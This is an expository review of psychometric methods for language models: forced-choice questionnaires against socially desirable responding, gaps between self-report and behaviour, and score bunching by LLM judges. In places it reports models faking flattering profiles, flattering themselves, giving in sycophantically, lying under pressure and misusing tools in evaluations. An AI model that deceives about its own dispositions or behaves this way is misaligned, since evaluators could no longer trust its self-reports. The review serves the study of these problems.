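Kensuke Okada, Yui Furukawa and Kyosuke Bunji built a questionnaire for this purpose in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, published in February 2026. They started with 98 Big Five statements and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate, from 1 to 9, how desirable the characteristic in each statement is in an adult. Each model rated every statement 30 times, and the average became the statement's desirability score.

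An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs. Each pair had to combine two different traits, each combination of traits had to occur three times, each trait had to appear 12 times, and no statement could be used twice. The program first minimised the largest difference in desirability within any pair, then the sum of the squared differences. The largest difference is 0.18 points and the average is 0.03. For example, "Respect others" is paired with "Remain calm under pressure" (both 9.00), and "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) with "Dislike myself" (1.02).

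The respondent compares two statements on a seven-point scale, from "LEFT statement describes me much more accurately" to the equivalent for the right, with "About the same" in the middle. The University of Illinois' *New research points to better way to assess noncognitive abilities* (2023) reports that, with human respondents, this graded format gives more reliable scores and is easier to answer than a plain choice between two options, and that it is harder to fake than a rating scale.

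### Why counting the choices fails

The obvious way to score such a test is to give a trait a point whenever the respondent prefers its statement. Each choice gives one trait a point at another's expense, so every respondent gets the same total. Someone well above average on all five traits could make the same choices, and get the same scores, as someone well below average on all five. Like ipsatizing (subtracting each respondent's own mean), counting choices shows which traits are strongest within a respondent but not whether one respondent has more of a trait than another.

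Forced choice also creates false correlations when the scores always add up to the same total. Five such scores with equal variances must correlate at −0.25 on average, however the traits are actually related.

### Each choice as a difference between two utilities

Thurstonian item response theory is meant to avoid this problem. It is named after L. L. Thurstone, whose 1927 law of comparative judgment, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains, gives each option a utility that varies at random around an expected value. In the version that Okada and his colleagues used, the utility of statement $j$ for respondent $i$ depends on the trait $t$ that the statement measures:

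$$\mu_{ij} = a_j\,\theta_{it}$$

The weight $a_j$ is how strongly the statement reflects the trait, and it is negative for reverse-keyed statements. The answer to pair $p$ depends on the difference between the utilities of the right and left statements,

$$\eta_{ip} = \frac{\mu_{iR} - \mu_{iL}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the difference on about the same scale as a single utility. The probability of answering $k$ or higher is then

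$$P(Y_{ip} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta_{ip} - \kappa_{p,k-1})}}$$

with six thresholds $\kappa$ for each pair that separate the seven answers. For the ordinary rating scale, the researchers used the same formula with $\mu_{ij}$ in place of $\eta_{ip}$.

An invented pair has "I keep my promises" (conscientiousness) on the left and "I comfort people who are upset" (agreeableness) on the right. Both weights are 1, and the thresholds run from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of 1. The respondent is 0.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness and 1.5 above average in agreeableness. The table compares honest answers with two ways of faking.

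| | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | $\eta$ | Prefers the right statement (5 to 7) | Rates the right statement 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 55% | 50% |
| Exaggerates both traits by 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 55% | 73% |
| Exaggerates agreeableness by 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.41 | 71% | 73% |

Exaggerating both traits equally raises the rating but does not affect the choice, although exaggerating only one trait does. If the left statement were "I break my promises", exaggerating both traits would raise one utility and lower the other, and $\eta$ would move by 1.41, while the utility for a single rating would move by 1. Forced choice without matching can therefore be easier to fake than a rating scale.

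### Nine models told to make a good impression

The experiment tested nine models, three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each model played 50 personas. The researchers drew each persona's Big Five scores at random, with realistic correlations between traits, and turned them into descriptions made of personality adjectives, with words such as "very" or "a bit" to show how strong each trait was. Every persona answered the same 60 statements in two formats, as ratings and as 30 pairs. It completed each format twice, once with instructions to be honest and once to give "a really good impression".

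The measure of faking is the average change in a trait estimate between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas. Neuroticism is reverse-scored, so a positive number always means a more flattering profile. With rating scales, every model shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits, by amounts comparable to those in people told to fake. With forced choice, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, though still noticeable in some models.

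However, under honest instructions, forced choice often recovered the personas' assigned scores less accurately than the rating scales did. For most models, the correlation between assigned and estimated scores still stayed above 0.50 with forced choice, which is acceptable by the study's standard.

The measure divides the average shift in scores by the standard deviation of the shifts, so it depends on how consistent the shift is across personas as well as how large. A shift of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 3, three times as much as a shift of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. This means the figures aren't comparable with Salecha and colleagues' human standard deviations. With 50 personas, the 95% interval around a shift near zero extends about 0.28 in each direction, beyond the 0.2 that the study treats as negligible, so some of the near-zero results could be small but real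 shifts.

### A uniform shift leaves almost no trace

A more basic problem is that the questionnaire can hardly detect the kind of faking seen on the rating scales. In all 30 pairs, the statements are either both flattering or both unflattering. A respondent who exaggerates all five traits equally moves both utilities in the same direction, as in the second row of the table above, and the difference between them barely changes.

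Where the answers contain no information, the statistical model estimates that every respondent is average, which is its starting assumption. That assumption is the same for honest and faked questionnaires, so the estimated shift between them would be close to zero even if a language model's answers were as dishonest as they were on the rating scale.

A truly admirable persona disappears for the same reason. The optimisation program did have to pair forward-keyed with reverse-keyed statements in at least 40% of cases, a standard way of pinning down a respondent's overall level. But all 12 such pairs involve neuroticism, the one trait where a low score is desirable. If neuroticism is recoded as emotional stability, no mixed pairs remain. Pairs that would fix the level, such as "I keep my promises" with "I lose my temper", are exactly the ones that matching on desirability excludes. (Unequal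 weights let a little information through.)

The loss is easy to estimate from the correlations used to generate the personas. Once neuroticism is reverse-scored, all five traits correlate positively, and 45% of the total variance lies in the personas' overall level, meaning how favorable they are across all five traits. A test that could not measure this level but measured everything else perfectly would produce estimates that correlate with the true traits at only 0.74.

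That gives two explanations for the weaker recovery. The other is test length, because the rating format collected 60 answers and forced choice only 30, as the study acknowledges. If length were the whole problem, a correlation of 0.70 would rise to about 0.81 with twice as many pairs. If the missing level is the problem, more pairs of the same kind won't help much. (The shorter format also makes faking look smaller, since extra noise in the estimates increases the standard deviation that the shift is divided by.)

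The existing data could largely settle this. A researcher could average each persona's five assigned scores, with neuroticism reversed, and check whether the forced-choice estimates recover that average. If they don't, forced choice has not made the models' answers more accurate about the overall level of the traits, and it is useful only for showing which traits are strong relative to the others.

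### Instructed faking, assigned personas and model raters

The experiment tested faking on request, but the worry about language models is that they flatter themselves unprompted. It measured the difference between two conditions, so any flattery already present under the honest instruction cancels out. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) studied unprompted bias by comparing real survey answers with those of models playing American voters. The models showed the bias, and rewording the questions reduced it. Reverse-coding gave mixed results, as it had for Salecha and colleagues. The voter study could compare the models' answers with real people's, but no such benchmark exists for a model describing itself.

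The personas provide a known standard for checking the answers, but they also make the task easier. A model that reads "you are extremely organised" and then prefers a statement about keeping to plans over one about making friends has understood its prompt. Without a persona, it may have no basis for choosing. Fourteen of the 30 pairs contain two unflattering statements, and an assistant asked whether it is more inclined to shirk its duties or get back at others could reasonably answer "About the same" every time.

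Having models rate desirability is less of a weakness than it sounds, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed almost perfectly with each other (a correlation of 0.99) and each correlated at 0.95 with human ratings of 100 trait adjectives. Still, a correlation of 0.95 across adjectives that range from awful to admirable allows errors of roughly a point on the nine-point scale, so people would probably find some pairs less evenly matched than the gap of 0.18 suggests. The models' own ratings are arguably the right ones to use for detecting their flattery. But the two raters were also among the nine respondents, so the pairs may be more evenly matched for them than for the other seven.

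Desirability also depends on the audience. The raters judged what is desirable in "an adult person", and a model presenting itself as a good assistant may rank the items differently. For example, one pair consists of "Don't talk a lot" and "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists". The two are almost equally neutral as human characteristics, but a model trained to avoid taking political sides has a reason to reject the second.

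### Models ranking statements about themselves

In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested models without personas. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated how similar each of 120 Big Five statements was to their "nature as an AI", and also ranked the statements in blocks of three. Statements in the same block could differ in desirability by up to two points on a ten-point scale, a much looser match than in the 2026 questionnaire.

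Li and colleagues report higher consistency for forced choice in five of the six models, but their indices for the two formats measure different things. GPT-4o scored 0.92 with forced choice and 0.73 with ratings. The forced-choice index is the share of presentation orders in which a model keeps its more common preference between two statements. It can't fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would average 0.66. The rating index is 1 minus one-seventh of the gap between the forward and recoded reverse means, and a model that answered at random would score close to 1.

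The rating index is more useful as a measure of directional response bias, because that gap is twice the bias. GPT-4o's 0.73 corresponds to an average bias of about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.33 corresponds to 2.3 points, when the largest possible bias is 3. (The index ignores the direction of the bias, and some of the gap may come from forward and reverse items that cover different facets of a trait.)

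The study scored the rankings by counting points, which affects its conclusions about personality. A statement ranked first earns its trait a point and one ranked third loses it a point, with the signs switched for reverse-keyed statements. If the three statements in a block are all flattering or all unflattering, the points sum to zero once neuroticism is recoded as emotional stability. Models that score high on conscientiousness, agreeableness and stability must then score low on extraversion or openness. The models scored much lower on extraversion than they did with ratings, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is closer to what models are really like, but the scoring rule alone could have produced the drop.

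The study also concludes that temperature, the setting that controls randomness, affects forced choice less. But it varied temperature only in the forced-choice test, so it has no comparison to support this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes adaptations of forced choice to language models as a "partial success", which seems fair.

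Response format also affects models' judgments outside personality questionnaires. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models assessed cover letters either separately or in pairs, and the two methods gave different results. This doesn't show whether forced choice reduces flattery, because the letters were not statements about the models themselves.

### Which habits disappear and which take their place

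Forced choice removes acquiescence because the model is not asked to agree with anything, and a constant added to both utilities cancels. A plain choice between two statements also rules out extreme and midpoint responding.

The graded version brings those two habits back. A model can answer "About the same" throughout or choose one end every time, and the statistical model can't correct for this because it uses the same thresholds for all respondents. If a model told to impress finds both statements equally impressive and always answers 4, its estimated traits all end up near average, and the average shift across a varied set of personas is close to zero. Forced choice would then seem to have resisted the faking, even though the estimates no longer distinguish the personas. Checking how well the assigned scores can be recovered from the faked questionnaires would reveal this.

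Forced choice introduces a new bias, a preference for the left or right statement. On the seven-point scale, high numbers mean the right-hand statement, so a model that favors high numbers will also favor the statement on the right. Estimates of position preference vary a lot by task. In *PerSo* (2026), where models chose between two persuaders, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three leaned toward the second. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), LLM judges compared each pair of responses twice, once in each order. They picked the response in first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the one in second position both times in 4.2%.

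How much a preference for one answer position distorts scores depends on how a test arranges its options. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of 20 models with 224 two-option scenarios, always showing the options in the same order. A check of the finished test could classify 141 items, and in 129 of them choosing the second option raised the score. A model with a slight preference for the second option would therefore appear more secular and more emancipated than it is. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but the records omit its size, and Didenko and colleagues plan to rerun part of the test with the order reversed.

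Okada and his colleagues randomised which statement went on the left, which turns a position preference into noise. Asking every question in both orders removes the position preference but doubles the number of questions. If a model's preference for statement X over Y is $\eta$ and its pull toward the right is $c$, its answers lean right by $c + \eta$ when X is on the right and by $c - \eta$ when X is on the left. Half the difference between these is the preference for X, and half their sum is the pull. The same arithmetic separates trait from bias on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

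Option labels such as A and B also need to be varied, since Didenko and colleagues cite evidence that models often favor a particular letter more than a particular position. The protocol in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) addresses both biases by showing each pair in both orders and labelling the options with two letters drawn at random from the alphabet.

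## Do corrected questionnaire scores predict what models do?

Removing a response style gives a more accurate record of how a model describes itself, but the description can still be wrong. Suppose a developer trains a model on many texts in which AI assistants are cautious. The model may agree that it handles risky requests carefully, deny that it answers them readily, and choose caution over an equally flattering quality, yet still answer nearly every risky request. Balanced keying and forced choice would not change its score, so researchers would find the error only by comparing the score with the model's behaviour.

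### A questionnaire about what assistants do

A Big Five questionnaire may fail to predict a model's behaviour because human personality traits are poor categories for describing models. Juan Manuel Contreras tried to rule out this explanation in June 2026 with *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The paper's questionnaire has 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 are statements rated on a five-point agreement scale, about half reverse-keyed, and 60 are scenarios with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

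A factor analysis of the 240 statements kept 100 of them and grouped them into five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (original and opinionated answers) and verbosity (preambles, caveats and offers to continue). Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the same factors appeared in both halves of the runs.

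To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected five responses to each from every model. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 responses on the five factors, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows how the models' average scores correlate.

| | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
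|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

People and judges largely agree about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly match what people saw. The mean is 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), which rules out even a moderate average relationship.

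### Correcting for unreliability

Noise in the human ratings could hide a real relationship. To measure it, Contreras randomly split each model's ratings into two halves, correlated the 25 averages from one half with those from the other, and adjusted the result for the smaller number of ratings. Charles Spearman's formula from 1904 then gives the effect of the noise:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

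Here $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the questionnaire score and $r_{yy}$ is that of the ratings. For verbosity these are 0.99 and 0.31, so even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.56. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by this maximum gives the corrected value of 0.71. The correlations for the other four factors stay near zero after the correction.

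The correction doesn't make the verbosity result any more certain. The interval around 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.56 widens it to about −0.3 to 1.3, which extends past the highest possible correlation, 1. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), though it predicted offers to continue somewhat better (0.35).

The near-zero results are uncertain too. For responsiveness and boldness, the intervals still allow corrected correlations of almost 0.7. The evidence against self-report is strongest for guardedness, where people's ratings were most reliable and the upper end of the interval is only about 0.2 after correction. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. (An earlier version of the analysis did report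 a positive correlation for guardedness. It had left out the recoding of items that count against a factor, and the faulty guardedness score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one.)

Spearman's correction removes random noise but not response styles, which count as reliable variance. This matters most for boldness and verbosity, because item selection left them with few reversed items. Contreras reports a gap of at most 0.22 points between forward and reverse items within a factor, but if this is an average over models, biases in opposite directions could cancel out. Contreras's data are public, so a researcher could estimate each model's bias and check whether the verbosity result holds after removing it.

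The 60 scenarios were meant to cover the same behaviours as the statements, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (mean correlation −0.07). So a model's self-description depends on how the question is put. The behaviour sample is also small, with only four requests for each factor. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

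### When a judge seems to confirm the questionnaire

On responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. A developer who used LLM judges to validate this scale would have concluded that it worked, and checking whether the judges agreed with one another would not have revealed the problem. After Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings was 0.67, so those features alone do not explain the agreement.

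The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but only in a single test without correction for the five factors. Noise also accounts for part of the difference, because the judges scored 100 responses per model, while a typical model received 37 human ratings, and a less noisy measure correlates more strongly with anything it is related to.

A second test avoids this problem. If one underlying quality explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings would have to be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. Noise in the human ratings lowers both sides of this comparison by the same proportion. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.18, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The data fit but don't establish Contreras's suggestion that judges' ratings and self-descriptions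 may both reflect an idea, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

### Stated traits against decisions

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared personality scores with decisions in 11 short scenarios. In one, the model is buying a plain metal cup for 99 points. It says how many extra points, from 0 to 99, it would pay for an artistic version and explains why in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 uses both answers to score the model's aesthetic sensitivity from 1 to 5.

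Yang and colleagues first tried the scenarios on people and kept only those in which people's decisions correlated with their scores on the matching questionnaire. This screening partly answers an objection in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that many behavioural tests of models use items whose link to the trait nobody has independently validated. The correlations range from 0.21 to 0.54 and are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers selected scenarios using the same kind of data.

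The gap between self-report and behaviour is the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over the Big Five. It was 0.445 for people and larger for 11 of the 14 models. GLM-5 rated its neuroticism at 1.08 on a five-point scale, but its decisions scored 3.39. MiniMax M2.5 rated its agreeableness at 4.58, but its decisions scored 2.51. Most models described themselves as less neurotic than their decisions suggested, as one would expect from socially desirable responding.

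However, a small gap doesn't show self-knowledge, because a model that stays near the middle in both tests will look consistent whatever the questions are about. Qwen3-1.7B has the smallest gap, 0.189, and its self-reports all lie between 3.00 and 3.17.

The gap also combines two things: models' general tendency to rate themselves favorably, and the failure of their self-reports to distinguish one model from another. Correlating the published self-reports with the decision scores across the 14 models isolates the second. The correlations are 0.45 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for openness, −0.10 for agreeableness, −0.17 for extraversion and −0.42 for neuroticism. None is statistically significant with so few models, but their average is close to zero, as in Contreras's study.

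### What percentile mapping assumes

Before computing the gap, Yang and colleagues converted GPT-5.4's scores to the human questionnaire scale. For example, if a judge score of 4 covers the 70th to the 90th percentile of a reference set of judge scores, the model receives the average questionnaire score of the people between those percentiles. This corrects for a judge that avoids the ends of the scale, because the conversion uses only the rank of each score.

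The result depends on whose judge scores form the reference set, which the paper doesn't specify. If the set contained the models' scores, the method would assume that models have the same distribution as the 94 people in the human sample. The average model would then always come out as an average person, which would hide any real difference between models as a group and people. The published averages suggest that the reference set was people's decisions. On neuroticism, people average 2.82 in the questionnaire and 2.89 in mapped decisions, while the models' mapped decisions average 3.18. A mapping based on the models' own scores should have brought their average close to 2.82.

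With people as the reference, the method needs two other assumptions. The first is that GPT-5.4 scores models and people by the same standard. This is plausible, since its scores for a mixed sample of 200 responses were almost always within one point of human raters' scores. The second, which is harder to defend, is that a person's rank in decisions can be treated as equivalent to the same rank in the questionnaire. With a correlation of 0.4, people at the 90th percentile in decisions would on average be at only about the 70th in the questionnaire, but the mapping gives them the 90th-percentile questionnaire score.

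This inflates the gap even for honest respondents. If both scores have the same mean and variance $\sigma^2$ and correlate at $\rho$, the expected squared difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Much of the human gap of 0.445 may therefore arise because a questionnaire only weakly predicts a single decision. The models' gaps should be compared with that figure rather than zero.

A similar problem affects one finding in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026). The study turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice, and compared 25 models' recommendations with how strongly the models endorsed the statements. To avoid situations with an obviously right answer, it used only those that divided a group of ten people. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended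 the impulsive option more than half the time. These results need not conflict, because there is no reason to equate the midpoint of the scale with recommending the impulsive option half the time. It is more telling that self-reports often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others.

### Where self-reports do predict behaviour

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Stated intentions predict them better, with correlations of around 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they would test, for example whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a particular gambling game. The other tasks measured sycophancy (whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing someone disagree),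 a model's honesty about its own confidence, and implicit bias.

Each model answered under 27 combinations of settings, such as temperature and system prompt. For each combination, the questionnaire covered two policies, such as cautious and gain-seeking play. The correlations therefore show whether a model's self-reports and behaviour change together, whereas Contreras compared different models.

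| | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Same conversation, response style subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | −0.37 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.16 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports predicted behaviour in the first three tasks about as well as human intentions do, with an average correlation of 0.40. Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour under the same conditions. For implicit bias, models made more stereotyped associations when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid them.

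Much of this success comes from the questionnaire influencing the behaviour. After answering questions about independent judgment, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in to disagreement, but in a new conversation they gave in most of the time. The average gap in ActTraitBench also fell, from 0.89 to 0.42 in seven models, when the decisions followed the questionnaire in the same conversation. Developers who want to predict behaviour in deployment should therefore test in separate conversations, where the model can't see its earlier answers.

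The correlation for honesty mostly persisted after that separation, but only because of a few models. It was 0.86 or higher in Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.15 or lower in seven of the other eight. Across all the tasks, only Haiku and Llama 3.3 still had clearly positive correlations. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable but didn't make any other model's behaviour match its self-reports.

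The last column of the table comes closest to testing whether a corrected score predicts behaviour better. Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted a model's answers about one policy from its answers about the opposite policy, did the same with its behaviour, and correlated the differences. A constant habit of choosing high or low numbers cancels, as it does with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The correlation for the card game doubled, while the one for sycophancy vanished. (The honesty figure can't be interpreted this way, because its two policies aren't opposites.)

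The card game result suggests that response style can hide a real relationship, but the two figures aren't fully comparable. The 0.22 is an average of correlations computed within each model, whereas the 0.46 pools 297 pairs of answers from all 11 models, so it also reflects differences between models in how strongly they react to a policy. The models could also see their questionnaire answers while they played.

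Models with higher average Big Five neuroticism scores also took fewer risks in the card game. This was the only success for Big Five scores among eight combinations of trait and task, tested on 11 models. In another combination, openness predicted implicit bias in the opposite direction from what theory suggests.

### Is the model describing itself?

A model's self-report may be accurate without reflecting any information specific to that model. If most assistants give in to pushback more often on some subjects than on others, a model could predict its own behaviour from general information about assistants. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this possibility in nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. They used nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. For each evaluation, they measured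 how a model's behaviour varied between situations and correlated this variation with several kinds of prediction.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's choice of which of two situations would affect it more | 0.22 |
| The model's estimate for itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
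| The model's estimate for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better when asked to compare situations, especially where they had flatly denied that they would ever misbehave. This gives some support to forced choice, though the models were choosing between situations, not statements about character. But they predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general, and their answers matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. In some evaluations, self-knowledge could have helped a lot, because models differed widely in which situations led them to break rules.

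When the question came with only a description, models put their own rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Asking about agents in general removes much of this self-flattery without losing accuracy, so it gives a better forecast, but it no longer measures the individual model.

Blandfort and Pawar also cite several studies in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings, including one by Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They point out that such studies need a comparison with what other models do, because agreement between statement and behaviour could come from general knowledge. The honesty result in Haiku and Llama 3.3 has the same limitation, since Kocielnik and colleagues didn't compare it with answers about assistants in general.

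Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by training them on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviours in the records but not other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before it.

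## Do language model judges bunch their scores?

Doctors use the clock-drawing test to screen for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock face showing ten past eleven, and a trained scorer rates the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four language models score 597 drawings from an American study of older people. Human scorers had given each score to about 100 of these drawings. The models gave more 1s and 4s than the human scorers did, and fewer 0s and 5s.

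GPT-5 scored 57 of the 97 true 0s as 1 and 60 of the 100 true 5s as 4. It gave the correct score to only 35% of the true 0s and 22% of the true 5s. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of the true 5s. Still, 92% of GPT-5's scores were within one point of the truth, about the same as for a vision transformer, an image model that the researchers trained on other drawings from the same study. This common measure can't reveal the problem, because a judge that scored every true 0 as 1 and every true 5 as 4, and made no other mistakes, would be within one point every time.

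| | Average error | Within one point | Impaired drawings flagged | Intact drawings passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained vision transformer | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

Zhang and colleagues' screening rule counts any score of 3 or below as impaired, so moving a drawing from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 4 doesn't change the decision. This weakens their argument that errors at the ends of the scale matter most for patients. The screening errors come from larger shifts. Gemini scored 72% of the intact drawings at 3 or below, which looks more like severity (a general harshness) than compression.

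### Habit or uncertainty?

A judge can only err upwards on a true 0 and downwards on a true 5, so any judge that makes mistakes compresses the ends of the scale a little. An uncertain judge that tries to minimise its squared error should compress them more, because its best score for a drawing is the average of the true scores the drawing might have. As with the guesses about survey respondents, the error is smallest when the scores spread $r$ times as widely as the true ones, where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The calibration slope, which is how much the judge's average score rises when the true score rises by one point, is then $r^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, a judge with no habit at all would have a slope of 0.64. On a balanced set of drawings, it would give true 0s about 0.9 on average and true 5s about 4.1.

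So compression alone doesn't reveal a style, and the evidence has to come from the comparison with the trained transformer. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the transformer's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096), a difference of a quarter of a point over the whole scale. Zhang and colleagues also report that 34.0% of GPT-5's scores erred toward the middle, compared with 25.6% of the transformer's. But GPT-5 made more errors overall. The published error figures imply that it missed the true score on about 57% of the drawings, compared with about 42% for the transformer, so roughly six in ten of each model's errors went toward the middle.

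The transformer's score distribution stays much closer to the true one, but it had a pool of about 50,000 drawings from which to learn where the human scorers separate a 0 from a 1. Its success shows that the drawings contain the necessary information, but not that GPT-5 had that information and avoided the end scores anyway.

GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings with a true score of 4 but to only 22 of those with a true score of 5, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish a 4 from a 5 as the human scorers did. Zhang and colleagues instead take the counts as evidence of a scoring tendency, since the model can use the top score but often doesn't when a drawing deserves it. But a judge that could tell the drawings apart and rarely gave a 5 would reserve its 5s for the best ones. The drawings GPT-5 scored 5 had a true average of at most 4.46, so a 4 would have been about as accurate.

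At the bottom of the scale, GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 true 0s and to only two of the true 1s. It could evidently tell some of these drawings apart, but a drawing had to be very poor to get a 0. It may have applied "not recognizable as a clock" more strictly than the scorers did. It would also be reasonable to expect few 0s, because the 97 in the balanced sample were the only ones in a test set of roughly 12,700 drawings.

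Existing data could separate the two explanations further. A researcher could group the drawings by the judge's score and average the true scores in each group. If the judge is only uncertain, each average should match the judge's score, as long as the test set has the mix of drawings the judge expects. If the judge avoids the ends of the scale, the drawings it scored 1 will average less than 1 and those it scored 4 will average more than 4. A researcher could also look only at drawings on which several human scorers agree, where most of the uncertainty should disappear but a habit of avoiding the ends should remain. Other checks are to change the numbers on the scale or to give the judge nothing to grade.

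### Favourite scores

Judges of text also bunch their scores, but often at or just below the top of the scale. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), five models graded answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Mistral-Small favoured 4, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges of translations bunched their scores around 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. "Central tendency" doesn't describe these scores, though it fits the clock scores reasonably well.

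Sato and colleagues attribute the bunching to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They compared four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after this training, and the base versions spread their scores more widely. But the base versions followed instructions poorly, so some of that spread may be random. Each score was also the average of ten attempts, and averaging gives even random answers a roughly bell-shaped distribution. For English-to-German translations, three of the four trained versions bunched their scores more than their base versions did, yet agreed better with human scores. The fourth, Gemma, bunched the most, and its correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 before training to 0.08 after.

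A model may favour a score because of the number itself or because of what the number means on the scale. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated these explanations by relabelling a five-point scale for news summaries as 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. Small Qwen 2.5 models favoured 2 both on the 0–4 scale, where it is the middle score, and on the 2–6 scale, where it is the worst and a model that kept to the middle would have chosen 4. Fujinuma recorded unreadable answers as the lowest score, which may have added to the 2s on the 2–6 scale. Llama models favoured 4 on the 2–6 scale, which could reflect a bias towards the number 4 or towards the middle score.

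For larger models, a score's meaning seems to matter more than its label. When Li, Dou and colleagues replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, the score distributions kept much the same shape for every judge except the smallest, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o, which favors a 4, therefore seems to favor the second-best grade, whatever its label.

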